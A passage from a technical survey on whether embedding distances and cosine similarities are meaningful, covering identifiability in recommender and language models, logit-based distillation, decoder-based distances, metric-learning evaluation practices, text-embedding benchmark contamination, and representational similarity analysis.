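The unique solution also has a weakness, because its similarities depend on the penalty's strength, λ. In the two-film example, the table of predictions contains two patterns, with strengths (singular values) of 4 and 2. Under their formula, a separate penalty lowers each of these by λ, which takes away a larger share of the weaker one. For λ below 2, the cosine between the films is then 1/(3 − λ), which is close to 0.33 for a very weak penalty, 0.5 for λ = 1 and 0.67 for λ = 1.5. Engineers normally tune λ to improve predictions, which also changes how similar the films appear. Steck and colleagues say it is an open question whether the unique solution gives the best similarities in practice.

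Steck and colleagues also ran a simulation, because they knew of no good measure of semantic similarity for real items. They invented 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, had the users choose items based on their preferred clusters and the items' popularity, and trained vectors with 50 dimensions. They plotted the cosines between items for three rescalings of the first model and for the unique solution of the second. The four plots look very different, even though three come from the same model with the same predictions and none of the rescalings was extreme. The comparison is only visual, so it shows how much the choice matters but not which choice recovers the clusters best. They expect deep networks to have similar or larger problems, since different layers often have different penalties, but their analysis covers only linear models.

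### Training on the cosine itself

One remedy is to use the cosine during training. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) argues that the fault lies in computing a cosine from vectors trained for inner products. If the vectors must have length 1 during training, stretching them will usually break that rule. Scaling them to length 1 afterwards doesn't help because it leaves the cosine unchanged. For example, (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine of 0.8 before and after. One therefore needs to find out whether the training loss used the scaled vectors, not just whether the model's embeddings have length 1. The loss does use scaled vectors in contrastive models such as CLIP, which learns to match images with captions.

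Bouhsine also offers a proof that the rule allows no stretch, but the proof doesn't account for changes on two axes cancelling out. Scaled to length 1, the original films are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Multiplying the first axis by 1.34 and the second by 0.45 gives (0.95, 0.32) and (0.95, −0.32). These also have length 1, but the cosine between them has risen from 0 to 0.8. A third film at (1, 0) would rule out this stretch, because its length would become 1.34.

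So the remedy works if the items point in enough different directions. When only the items need to have length 1, ruling out every linear map except rotations and reflections takes at least k(k + 1)/2 items in k dimensions, which is 3 items for two dimensions and about 4.7 million for 3,072. A model that embeds any text should easily meet this requirement, but a shop with a few thousand products and long vectors might not.

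### What a language model's predictions leave open

Language models have a larger freedom of the same kind. At its last step, a language model has an embedding vector f(x) for the text so far and an unembedding vector g(y) for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The inner product of f(x) and g(y) is the token's score, or logit. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Many image classifiers end the same way, with classes in place of tokens.

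An invertible matrix can rotate, stretch or shear the space, as long as the change can be undone. For any such matrix A, multiplying every embedding by A and every unembedding by the transpose of A's inverse leaves every score unchanged. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that adding the same vector to all the unembeddings doesn't change the probabilities either.

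*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) restates an earlier theorem in the other direction. If two models with M-dimensional embeddings give the same probabilities for every input and output, their embeddings differ only by an invertible linear map. The theorem requires a diversity condition. Given a reference input and a reference output, there must be M other inputs whose embeddings differ from the reference input's embedding in linearly independent directions, and the same must hold for the unembeddings of M other outputs relative to the reference output.

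The proof uses the fact that the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of a token y and the reference token y₀ equals the inner product of f(x) with g(y) − g(y₀). If two models assign the same probabilities, these inner products are also equal. M independent differences between unembeddings give enough equations to solve for f(x), which equals the other model's embedding of x multiplied by a matrix that is the same for every x.

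GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, can easily meet the condition because it has about 50,000 tokens and embeddings with on the order of a thousand dimensions. A classifier with 10 classes and 512 dimensions cannot, because its unembeddings differ in at most nine independent directions. The remaining 503 or more directions don't affect the predictions, so two photographs could be any distance apart in them and still get identical ones. *The Geometry of Multiclass Classification* (2026) points out that a final linear layer can hide directions in this way.

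An invertible linear map preserves straight lines and midpoints, but it can change lengths, angles and nearest neighbours. If a linear classifier (a probe) can detect a concept from the embeddings, one can still do so after the map. The map can send any 100 linearly independent vectors to any other 100 linearly independent vectors, so for 100 such items in a space of 3,072 dimensions, the model's predictions are compatible with every possible ranking of the distances between them. Two language models could make identical next-word predictions even if "cat" were closest to "tiger" in one model's embeddings and to "dolphin" in the other's.

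The same caution applies to treating concepts as directions and judging how related they are by the angle between them. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that two different features can have almost the same direction even though linear probes can read both. Different features must be nearly perpendicular only if their vectors and the probes are also kept close to length 1.

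Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, tested such maps on two small trained networks, one for handwritten digits and one for the photographs in CIFAR-10. Cain transformed the last hidden layer and put the inverse into the classifier that follows it, so every prediction stayed the same. Cosines between digits changed by 0.13 on average, and those between photographs by 0.05. Cain also compared each item's ten nearest neighbours before and after, dividing the number of neighbours in both lists by the number in either. The result was 0.72 for both networks, so about eight of the ten neighbours typically stayed. Because Cain inserted these maps by hand, the experiment shows that distances can change this much without changing the predictions, but separately trained networks may differ by less. Training the same model several times and comparing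 the distances would show how much they differ.

### When two models almost agree

Separately trained models never give exactly the same probabilities, so the theorem would be more useful if nearly equal probabilities implied nearly equivalent embeddings. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is the average logarithm of the ratio of the first model's probability for an outcome to the second's, with outcomes drawn from the first model. It is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are the same.

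Nielsen and colleagues proved that a small KL divergence does not make embeddings similar, by constructing pairs of models.

1. In the first model, all unembeddings have the same length ρ, and each input's embedding points most closely towards the unembedding of the right answer.
2. The second model has the same unembeddings, but shuffled among the answers. Each input's embedding moves along with its answer.
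3. As ρ grows, both models become almost certain of the same answers. They still disagree about the remaining answers, but those have so little probability that the KL divergence hardly registers it.

The first model might place pictures of cats next to pictures of tigers, while the second places them next to pictures of dolphins. When Nielsen and colleagues built such a pair, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 at ρ = 3 to 0.0001 at ρ = 18. They measured the similarity of the embeddings by mean canonical correlation, which is 1 if one set is an invertible linear map of the other and 0 if the two have no linear relation. This correlation never rose above 0.001. So two models can both come arbitrarily close to a perfect training loss and still have embeddings that no linear map relates.

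They found something similar in networks not built for the purpose. They repeatedly trained a classifier with two-dimensional embeddings on CIFAR-10. Trucks were between automobiles and ships in one run, and between automobiles and horses in another. The test losses were almost the same, at 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation was only 0.55. This is evidence that equal performance doesn't guarantee similar embeddings, but it doesn't directly illustrate the theorem, because the KL divergence between the two models was about 1.1, which is not small. Two dimensions are also unusually few, and they force ten classes into a ring where each has only two neighbours. In a separate experiment on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar embeddings, so large models may differ less than the worst case allows.

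In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) replace the KL divergence with the logit distance, which does give a lower bound on how similar two models' representations are. It is the root-mean-square difference between the two models' scores, after subtracting each input's average score. Unlikely answers count as much as likely ones, so shuffling them now adds substantially to the distance. The mean canonical correlation is at least 1 − d²/(mμ), where d is the logit distance, m is the number of dimensions, and μ is the variance of the first model's scores in the weakest of the m directions they use.

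A small KL divergence implies a small logit distance only if every answer has some minimum probability τ, and even then the guarantee is very weak. The squared logit distance can be as large as 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ is at most 1/50,000, so the factor is at least 23 million.

The difference matters for distillation, in which a student network learns to copy a teacher. One experiment in the 2026 paper used artificial images of birds from 33 classes, each with one of 33 attributes such as a crest colour. The teacher learned both the class and the attribute. The students learned only from the teacher's class predictions, and a linear probe tested whether their embeddings contained the attribute.

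| Network | Accuracy on classes | Accuracy on attributes | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student trained on absolute logit differences | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Student trained on squared logit differences | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

Guessing the attributes would give an accuracy of about 0.03. The first student is slightly better than its teacher at identifying the bird, but it has lost almost all the information about the attribute that a linear probe could recover from the teacher. Finding a concept in the teacher therefore doesn't show that an equally accurate student has it too.

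However, the students trained on logits also ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence, so the gap may partly reflect how well each loss could be optimised. Nielsen and colleagues studied only the last layer and have not yet tested language models. They also warn that matching logits can copy noise if the teacher's scores for unlikely answers are meaningless. Even a logit distance of zero fixes the embeddings only up to a linear map, so it doesn't make the cosines in either model meaningful.

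### Choosing an inner product on stated grounds

If the outputs don't fix an inner product, people can choose one and justify the choice. A common choice is whitening, which transforms the vectors so that every direction has the same variance. Cain explains that computing cosines after whitening is equivalent to using a different inner product on the original vectors. If two models' embeddings differ by an invertible linear map, whitening both leaves at most a rotation or reflection between them. Rotations and reflections preserve distances, so distances after whitening are identifiable whenever the embeddings are identifiable up to such a map.

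But whitened distances depend on which items were used to compute the variances. When there are only as many items as dimensions, whitening about the origin makes all of them perpendicular, whatever the data were. The example has two films in two dimensions, so their cosine is 0 in all three versions, and this agreement doesn't show that whitening worked. A sensible result needs many more items than dimensions, and a reason for choosing that collection of items.

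*Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) describes a "causal inner product" that some researchers use for language models. It is meant to make two concepts perpendicular if they can vary separately, as a word's gender and its language can. In practice, researchers whiten with the covariance of the unembeddings, giving every token in the vocabulary the same weight, however rare it is. Weighting tokens by how often they occur would give different angles.

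*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) treats a value near zero for this inner product as a sign that two concepts are separable. This inference depends on the assumption that whitening with the vocabulary produces the right inner product. If it doesn't, separable concepts may have a large value and entangled ones may have a value near zero.

### Measuring distance through what the model produces

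Another approach is to define distance by the outputs a model produces from its vectors. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, argue that two embeddings should count as close if they lead to similar output probabilities, and measure this with the KL divergence. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a local version, the Fisher information metric, which measures how fast the probabilities change as an embedding moves. Both measures depend only on the outputs, so two models with the same outputs will have the same distances.

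The KL divergence isn't a metric, because it depends on the order of the two embeddings. This geometry also has two kinds of midpoint. Park and colleagues took a CLIP-type model's embeddings of "a black dog" and "a white dog" and moved along the straight line between them. At the midpoint, a picture of a black-and-white dog was more probable than at either end. A second path, straight in terms of the average output vector, instead gives a mixture of black dogs and white dogs.

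The drawback of this approach is that it ties similarity to one task. "The capital of France is" and "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" should both be followed by "Paris", so a distance based on next-token probabilities puts them close together. This correctly reflects the model's next-word predictions but is an odd way to measure similarity in meaning.

Generative models allow a related solution. In these models, a decoder turns each point in a "latent" space into an output such as an image. Training leaves much more than linear maps free, because a different decoder can undo any smooth, reversible warping of the latent space. Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, avoid the problem by measuring distance along the outputs. They decode every point on a path between two latent points and measure the length of the decoded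 path. The distance between the two points is the length of the shortest such path.

Suppose the outputs lie on a half-circle of radius 1 and the latent space is the interval from 0 to 1. One decoder sends z to the angle 180° × z, and another sends it to 180° × (z + z²)/2. With a suitable spread of latent points, both models generate exactly the same data. For the outputs at 0°, 81° and 180°, the distances are as follows.

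| Distance | From 0° to 81° | From 81° to 180° |
|---|---|---|
| Latent space of the first decoder | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Latent space of the second decoder | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Along the outputs, either decoder | 1.41 | 1.73 |

The middle point is closer to a different end in each of the two latent spaces, but the distance along the half-circle is the same for both spaces.

The general proof needs four assumptions. The latent space must be compact, which in practice means restricting it to a bounded region. No two latent points may have the same output. Every small movement in latent space must change the output. All the decoders considered must cover the same set of outputs. Syrota and colleagues also prove that straight-line distance in the latent space can be identifiable only if the surface formed by the outputs has no curvature. A half-circle has no curvature in this sense, so a decoder can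 run along it at constant speed, but a surface shaped like part of a sphere has no such decoder.

The second assumption is the hardest to meet, since ordinary variational autoencoders, a common kind of generative model, don't guarantee it. Syrota and colleagues therefore tested one model that meets all four assumptions, on images of three handwritten digits, and another that may violate the second assumption, on photographs of faces. They trained each model 30 times from different starting points and measured the distances between the same 100 pairs of images each time. For each pair, they divided the standard deviation of the 30 distances by their mean. Distances along the outputs varied less than straight-line distances in both experiments, so the method seems to help even without the full guarantee. Distances along the outputs still varied, as expected from models that fit the data slightly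 differently.

This experiment tested only stability. The result still depends on how one measures distance between outputs, and for photographs the usual choice compares pixels, which is a poor guide to whether two faces look alike. Syrota and colleagues reply that most data come with units of measurement, and that stating the choice openly is better than hiding it. Their reply is more convincing for measurements of gene activity, one of their examples, than for pictures. Computing each distance also requires a separate small optimisation, and text-embedding models usually lack the decoder that the method needs.

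### Distances that track word frequency

A distance that comes out the same in every training run can still reflect the wrong thing. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity for High Frequency Words*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) studied BERT, a 2018 Google language model that gives a word a different vector in each sentence. They used about 5,400 pairs of sentences that share a word, with expert labels for whether the word has the same meaning in both. "Avoid" has the same meaning in avoiding gamblers and avoiding a ball, but "carry" has different meanings in carrying camping gear and sound carrying over water.

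Zhou and colleagues counted a pair as having the same meaning if the cosine between the two vectors was above 0.8, the threshold that worked best on the training data. In the tenth of examples with the most frequent words, experts had labelled 54 per cent as having the same meaning, but only 25 per cent had a cosine above the threshold. This gap does not seem to arise only because common words have more meanings, since the cosine still fell with frequency among pairs with the same label after controlling for the number of dictionary senses. They found the same pattern in a second dataset, where people rated the similarity of different words on a scale from 1 to 10.

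The likely reason is that BERT spreads the vectors of common words more widely. Zhou and colleagues collected ten occurrences of each of 39,621 words and found the smallest sphere that contained each word's ten vectors. The sphere's radius had a correlation of 0.62 with the logarithm of the word's frequency. Two uses of a common word can therefore be far apart simply because the word was common in the training text.

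A simple correction for word frequency barely helps. The cosine alone explained 44.3 per cent of the variation in the human ratings, and adding frequency raised this only to 44.6 per cent. The cosine also agreed with the experts' labels on only about 66 per cent of pairs. Newer embedding models train on the cosine directly and may behave differently, which is easy to check by sorting the items by frequency and comparing the model's errors in each group. Without this check, a finding that one set of concepts is more tightly clustered than another may only mean that its words are rarer.

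## Testing a trained distance on classes it has not seen

Recommender systems and language models learn distances as a by-product of predicting something else. In metric learning, engineers train the distance itself, using examples of items that belong together and items that don't. Face recognition and product search use this method. Metric learning removes some of the freedom described above, because training acts on the same distance that people later use. But the examples usually record only whether two items belong together, not how alike they are. A network can also learn to group the classes in its training data without learning anything that carries over to new ones.

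### From a matrix to a network

A simple trainable distance is the Mahalanobis distance, named after the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis. For two lists of measurements x and y, it is

d(x, y) = √((x − y)ᵀ M (x − y)),

where M is a symmetric matrix of weights with no negative eigenvalues. If M has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, this is the Euclidean distance. Mahalanobis used the inverse of the measurements' covariance matrix, which gives the distance after whitening. Metric learning instead chooses M to fit the examples.

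Suppose two numbers describe each photograph, one for the shape of the object and one for the brightness of the background. A dog on snow is at (1, 5), a dog on grass at (2, 1) and a truck on snow at (4, 5). By Euclidean distance, the dog on snow is 4.1 from the other dog but only 3.0 from the truck. If M gives shape a weight of 1 and brightness a weight of 0.01, the distance between the dogs falls to 1.1, and the distance from the dog on snow to the truck stays at 3.0.

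Every such M equals LᵀL for some matrix L, so the Mahalanobis distance is the Euclidean distance after multiplying every vector by L. Deep metric learning replaces L with a neural network f and measures the distance between f(x) and f(y). Because f can be nonlinear, it can separate classes that no matrix could.

### The contrastive and triplet losses

The contrastive loss works on pairs. Write dₚ for the distance between two items of the same class, dₙ for the distance between two items of different classes, and [z]₊ for z if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The loss is

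[dₚ − m₁]₊ + [m₂ − dₙ]₊.

The contrastive loss is zero when items of the same class are at most m₁ apart and items of different classes are at least m₂ apart. Engineers often set m₁ to 0, which pulls each class towards a single point. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) note in *A Metric Learning Reality Check* that using the same thresholds for all pairs is a theoretical drawback, because some classes differ much more than others.

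The triplet loss compares two distances from the same item, the anchor a. The positive p has the anchor's class and the negative n has a different one. With a margin m, the loss is

[d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m]₊.

The triplet loss is zero when the negative is at least the margin m farther from the anchor than the positive is. The number of possible triplets grows with the cube of the number of items, and most of them soon have zero loss, so engineers usually search each batch for harder ones.

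Suppose the margin is 0.2 and photographs of dogs are 0.1 apart. The loss is then zero for any photograph of another class that is at least 0.3 from the dogs. Both of these arrangements satisfy it:

| Arrangement | Dog–wolf | Dog–truck | Triplet loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0 |

More photographs of dogs, wolves and trucks would not help to choose between A and B, because the labels don't indicate that a wolf is more like a dog than a truck is. The contrastive loss also doesn't distinguish between distances beyond its threshold m₂. A trained network will probably still put the wolf closer to the dog, because the two look alike and the network usually starts from one pretrained on millions of images. That order comes from the pretraining and the look of the photographs, and the loss does not enforce it.

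Both losses can also have the same nonzero value for different sets of distances. Tseytlin and Makarov (2021), in *Hotel Recognition via Latent Image Embeddings*, show that with a margin of 0.1, the triplet loss is 0.1 whether the positive and the negative are both 0.9 from the anchor or both 0.1 from it. In their example for the contrastive loss, m₁ is 0.2 and m₂ is 0.5. The loss is 0.3 when the positive and the negative are both 0.4 from the anchor, and also when the positive is at 0.1 and the negative at 0.2, although the positive is closer than the negative only in the second case.

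Another family of methods, classification losses, trains one vector per class and pulls each item's embedding towards its class's vector. After training, engineers discard the class vectors, because a new class has none, and keep the embeddings. These losses use the same labels, so they provide no more information about wolves and trucks.

### How to set up a fair test

A product-search engine has to handle products that didn't exist during its training, so the relevant test uses new classes, not just new photographs of old ones. Three image collections have been standard for this test: CUB200 (11,788 photographs of 200 bird species), Cars196 (16,185 photographs of 196 car models), and Stanford Online Products, or SOP (120,053 photographs of 22,634 products). Researchers conventionally train on half of the classes and test on the other half. A fair comparison takes several more steps, most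 of which Musgrave and colleagues set out.

1. **Split the classes three ways.** Training classes set the network's weights, validation classes guide every choice of settings, and test classes serve only for the final score. Musgrave and colleagues divided the first half of the classes into four parts, trained on three and validated on the fourth, in all four combinations. They kept the second half for the test.
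2. **Keep everything else equal.** All methods should start from the same pretrained network and use the same embedding size, image cropping and batch size.
3. **Tune every method equally hard.** Each loss got 50 rounds of an automatic search for its best settings, including the margins.
4. **Repeat the training.** They trained ten times with the best settings and reported averages with 95 per cent confidence intervals.
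5. **Score the starting network too.** Otherwise, readers can't tell how much the training added.
6. **Look beyond the first neighbour.** The usual score, Recall@1, is the share of queries whose nearest neighbour has the right class, and it ignores all other neighbours.

Musgrave and colleagues recommend a score called MAP@R, short for mean average precision at R, where R is the number of other items in the collection that share the query's class. To score one query, we take its R nearest neighbours. At each rank i that holds a correct item, we compute the precision, which is the share of correct items among the first i. We add these values and divide by R. The final score is the average over all queries.

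Suppose ten photographs show the same bird species as the query, but only the first of the query's ten nearest neighbours is correct. Only rank 1 contributes, with a precision of 1, so MAP@R is 1/10 = 0.1. If the tenth neighbour is also correct, the precision there is 2/10, and MAP@R rises to (1 + 0.2)/10 = 0.12. If the second neighbour is correct instead of the tenth, the precision there is 2/2, and MAP@R is (1 + 1)/10 = 0.2. Recall@1 is 1 in all three cases, and would also be 1 if all ten neighbours were correct.

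Another common score, normalised mutual information (NMI), measures how well clusters of the embeddings match the classes. It tends to be high when there are many classes. A GoogleNet with random weights scored 81 out of 100 on SOP, compared with 24 on CUB200.

### What a fair test found in 2020

By 2019, many metric learning papers were reporting improvements of more than 100 per cent over the contrastive loss, which dates from 2006. Musgrave and colleagues traced much of the reported improvement to the way researchers ran the comparisons.

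- **Different starting networks.** One widely cited paper from 2017 used a network called ResNet50 and compared its results with those of methods that used GoogleNet. Before any metric learning, Recall@1 on CUB200 is already 48.7 per cent for ResNet50 and 41.1 for GoogleNet.
- **No validation classes.** Most papers checked accuracy on the test classes during training and reported the best value, so they had fitted their choices to the test.
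- **Weak baselines.** An influential implementation from 2016 used only a small part of the pairs and triplets in each batch and set the triplet margin to 1, when the best value is usually about 0.1. Later papers copied its low scores instead of running the old losses again.

They then tested 13 losses on the same network architecture, one of them a second time with a special method for choosing pairs. The table gives MAP@R in per cent for embeddings that join the outputs of the four cross-validation networks.

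| Dataset | No metric learning | Triplet (2006) | Contrastive (2006) | Best loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB200 | 14.2 | 23.7 | 26.5 | 26.7 (CosFace, 2018) |
| Cars196 | 5.9 | 23.0 | 24.9 | 28.1 (Multi-Similarity, 2019) |
| SOP | 23.4 | 43.4 | 44.4 | 47.4 (ArcFace, 2019) |

Training on other classes helps, since every loss did far better than the starting network. The choice of loss matters much less. The newer losses lead by about 3 points on Cars196 and SOP, which is well outside the confidence intervals but far short of a doubling. By Recall@1, the contrastive loss came first on CUB200 and was within 5 per cent of the best score on the other two datasets.

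A trained distance can also score well on Recall@1 when most of a query's R nearest neighbours belong to other classes. On Cars196, CosFace ranked an image of the right car model first for 86 per cent of queries, but on average only 37 per cent of a query's R nearest neighbours showed that model.

A year earlier, Fehérvári, Ravichandran and Appalaraju (2019) had reached part of the same conclusion in *Unbiased Evaluation of Deep Metric Learning Algorithms*. They ran 12 methods under nearly equal conditions and found that the published ranking did not hold. On Cars196, structured clustering rose from its published Recall@1 of 58.1 to 73.3, and margin loss fell from 79.6 to 70.4. However, they found larger differences between methods, with the triplet loss 16 points behind the best method on Cars196, whereas Musgrave and colleagues found a gap of 9 points for single networks. Fehérvári and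 colleagues describe a search for the best settings but no validation classes, and their embedding sizes were not all equal, so Musgrave and colleagues provide better evidence on the size of the gaps. Both studies cover only a few image collections and older networks.

### Whether different losses learn the same features

Networks trained with different losses can score similarly but rely on different image features. In *Do Different Deep Metric Learning Losses Lead to Similar Learned Features?*, Kobs, Steininger and colleagues (2022) examined the 14 sets of trained networks from the 2020 study. For each test image, they mapped which pixels most influenced the embedding, then correlated the maps from different networks. On Cars196 and CUB200, the average correlations were about 0.86 and 0.90, whichever losses they compared. Much of this agreement came from the shared starting network, whose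 maps had correlations of about 0.75 and 0.87 with those of the trained networks. The choice of loss mattered more on SOP, where maps from networks trained with contrastive or triplet-type losses correlated at about 0.6 with each other but only about 0.5 with maps from networks trained with classification losses.

Kobs and colleagues' other experiment tests more directly what a distance means. They rendered 100,000 images of six car models, varying the angle, colour, lighting and camera height independently, and measured how strongly images with the same value of a property clustered together. On their scale, 0 is chance and anything above about 2.6 is statistically significant.

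| Property | Starting network | Contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|
| Car model | 50.6 | 58.3 |
| Angle of the car | 36.3 | 39.6 |
| Camera height | 20.8 | 20.9 |
| Height of the sun | 8.6 | 8.2 |
| Background brightness | 6.8 | 2.1 |

The training labels identified only the car model. Training removed most of the influence of the background but did not reduce the influence of the viewing angle. The other losses showed the same overall pattern. The distance such a network gives between two photographs therefore reflects differences in viewing angle as well as differences between the cars. Retrieval can still work because the car model has the strongest influence on the distance. Averaging over many photographs from a balanced set of angles gives a better comparison of two car models, though factors other than the cars may still affect the result. Rendered cars also differ from the photographs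 used in training, so the exact values may not hold for real photographs.

### Whether the criticism still holds

Newer image networks have changed the scores more than the conclusion. *All You Need to Know About Training Image Retrieval Models* (Berton, Musgrave and Masone, 2025) tried 34 losses and compared the best 12 on DINOv2, a much stronger pretrained network, with separate training, validation and test classes. The choice of loss again mattered little on CUB200 and Cars196. On SOP and iNaturalist, a large collection of species photographs, the better choice depended on the batch size. Classification losses did well with small batches, and contrastive losses overtook them at around 256 to 512 images. Musgrave worked on both studies, so this isn't an independent replication.

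On CUB200, DINOv2 without any further training did about as well as the trained versions, so a good score there is no evidence that the metric learning worked. A network pretrained on a huge collection of images has also probably been trained on pictures of many of the test species, with or without their names, so those species may not be truly "unseen".

*Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026) also compares losses, applying eight of them to the newer network DINOv3. The contrastive loss, now two decades old, came within two points of the best loss in Recall@1, scoring 85.3 against 86.9 on SOP and 80.6 against 81.6 on iNaturalist.

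The criticised habits persist. *Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Metric Learning* (2025) still relies on Recall, NMI and a related clustering score. The 2026 paper, though otherwise careful, includes one comparison that uses scores copied from the original papers on competing methods. Tseytlin and Makarov, in contrast, applied the 2020 procedure to their own loss, the sum of the contrastive and triplet losses. Its MAP@R on CUB200 was 0.258, compared with 0.260 for the contrastive loss alone. It did better on photographs of hotel rooms, with 0.039 compared with 0.031, but the hotels in that test had also appeared in training.

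### Text benchmarks and unseen datasets

Text-embedding models have a similar problem, with whole datasets in place of classes. The Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB) tests models on many datasets and compares their results on a public leaderboard. Many of these datasets include training data that developers can use, so a model may be tested on questions very similar to those it was trained on, even if it hasn't seen the test questions themselves.

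Chung, Kerboua and colleagues (2025), in *Maintaining MTEB*, describe a "zero-shot score", which is the share of a benchmark's datasets that a model did not train on. A model that trained on 10 of 40 datasets would get 75 per cent. On the older English version of MTEB, they found that the top-ranked models had reached their positions by training on benchmark tasks, and that models with lower benchmark scores might generalise better. However, one strong model, e5-mistral-7b-instruct, has a zero-shot score of 95 per cent, so a model can do well with little training on the benchmark's tasks.

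At first, the leaderboard showed only models with a perfect zero-shot score or unknown training data. Users objected that this hid good models whose developers had been honest about their training data, and the maintainers dropped the filter. Readers now have to check the zero-shot score themselves, and that score is only as reliable as the developers' disclosures.

Private test data would avoid this dependence. Hugging Face introduced a retrieval benchmark, RTEB, that combines public and private datasets, because models often do worse in real use than on public tests (InfoQ, 2025). However, the maintainers have temporarily removed the column for private results, according to a note on MTEB's *RTEB Multilingual* leaderboard.

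Another approach is to reword the public tests. Frank and Afli (2026), in *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)*, had a language model paraphrase, shorten, lengthen or translate the texts just before each test. On 19 English datasets, the scores of 11 models fell by 8.4 points on average, or by 4.6 without translation. NV-Embed-v2 dropped from first place to fourth. Larger models scored higher overall, but the gap between scores on the original and rewritten texts remained at around five points in most cases.

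Some of this drop may come from changes in meaning. Human raters gave the English rewrites an average quality score of 4.1 out of 5. In a small additional study, people's similarity ratings for a pair of sentences, on a scale from 0 to 5, changed by at most one point after rewriting in 88 to 96 per cent of cases. The drop therefore doesn't prove that models had learned the benchmark's texts, but it does show that a difference of a few points on a leaderboard can depend on wording. Such a difference is weak evidence that one model's distances reflect meaning better than another's.

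### From good retrieval to graded distances

A high MAP@R on unseen classes, well above the starting network's score, is good evidence that the training carried over. It supports using the distance to find items of the same class in similar material. This is a limited form of the claim that a model has the right neighbours, because the target is only whether two items share a class.

Even a perfect score puts almost no constraint on the distances between classes. A test on 100 bird species involves 4,950 pairs of species. Any ranking of the distances between these pairs can be produced in 99 dimensions, and networks in these tests often use 128 or more. If the photographs of each species are close enough together, MAP@R is 1 for any of these rankings, including one that puts a sparrow nearer to an albatross than to a finch. An imperfect score doesn't show which classes are closer either,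 because a search for dogs that returns a wolf gets the same score as one that returns a truck.

The sizes of distances are also unreliable across different parts of the space. Suppose one query has a similarity of 0.9 to its relevant item and 0.7 to an irrelevant one, and another query has similarities of 0.6 and 0.4. Each query ranks its own items perfectly, so the average precision is 1 for both. But the first query's irrelevant item has a higher similarity than the second query's relevant item. *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* measures this inconsistency by ranking the pairs from all queries in one list by similarity. The correct pairs are at ranks 1 and 3, so the pooled score is (1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83.

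The effect is large in trained networks. *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* used similarity thresholds to decide which items match a query, and scored the results by F1, which combines precision and recall. A network trained with a loss that optimises each query's own ranking had an average F1 on SOP of 76.2 when every query had its own best threshold, and 57.6 when all queries shared one. A new loss that optimises the pooled list raised the shared-threshold result only to 59.3. The same cosine can therefore indicate a match for one product and a mismatch for another. This makes it risky to interpret 0.8 as "twice as similar" as 0.4, or even as more similar when the pairs have no item in common.

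Testing whether learned distances capture degrees of similarity between unseen classes requires a reference for how similar those classes are. For birds, one could average the distances between photographs for each pair of test species and check whether the pairs rank in the same order as in a taxonomy. Running the same check on the starting network would show whether any agreement was there before metric learning began. Where no taxonomy exists, people can judge similarity instead, for example by picking the odd one out of three items.

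## Choosing a measure to compare two representations

To compare a model's distances with a taxonomy, people's judgements or another model, researchers need a measure of how well the two agree. They have proposed dozens. The same pair of representations can score perfectly on one measure and near zero on another, so a reported similarity means little unless the reader knows which differences the measure ignores.

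### Two ways around mismatched coordinates

The coordinates of one network's representation have no counterparts in another's. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021) point out in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* that a direct comparison would find a difference even between two networks that differ only in the order of their neurons. Real networks also differ by rotations, and often in their number of neurons.

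One solution is to find the rotation or other map that best aligns one set of points with the other, and then measure the remaining difference. The simplest version is linear regression, which predicts each coordinate of one representation from all the coordinates of the other and reports the share of variance explained. This share depends on the direction of prediction. If one network represents size and colour and another represents only size, the first predicts the second perfectly, but not the other way round.

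The other solution is to compare relations among items, using the two networks' dissimilarity matrices or inner-product matrices. These matrices are the same size regardless of how many neurons each network has, but both networks must process the same items.

In the formulas below, X and Y are the two representations, with a row for each item and a column for each coordinate. We centre both by subtracting each column's average. ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and ‖X‖∗ is the sum of its singular values.

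### Comparing tables with RSA and CKA

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) has three steps.

1. Compute the distance between every pair of items in each system.
2. List the distances from both systems in the same order, with each pair once.
3. Correlate the two lists, usually with Spearman's correlation, which replaces each distance with its rank.

Suppose one system places four items at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line, and the other places them at 0, 1, 2 and 9.

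| Pair | Distance in X | Distance in Y | Rank in X | Rank in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st–2nd | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1st–3rd | 2 | 2 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 1st–4th | 3 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| 2nd–3rd | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2nd–4th | 2 | 8 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 3rd–4th | 1 | 7 | 2 | 4 |

Tied distances share the average of their ranks. The correlation between the two columns of ranks is 12.5/√(15 × 17), or 0.783.

With Euclidean distances, rotating, shifting or rescaling either system leaves this score unchanged. The score depends only on the ranks of the distances, so any other change that preserves their order also leaves it unchanged. For example, moving the last item from 9 to 90 has no effect.

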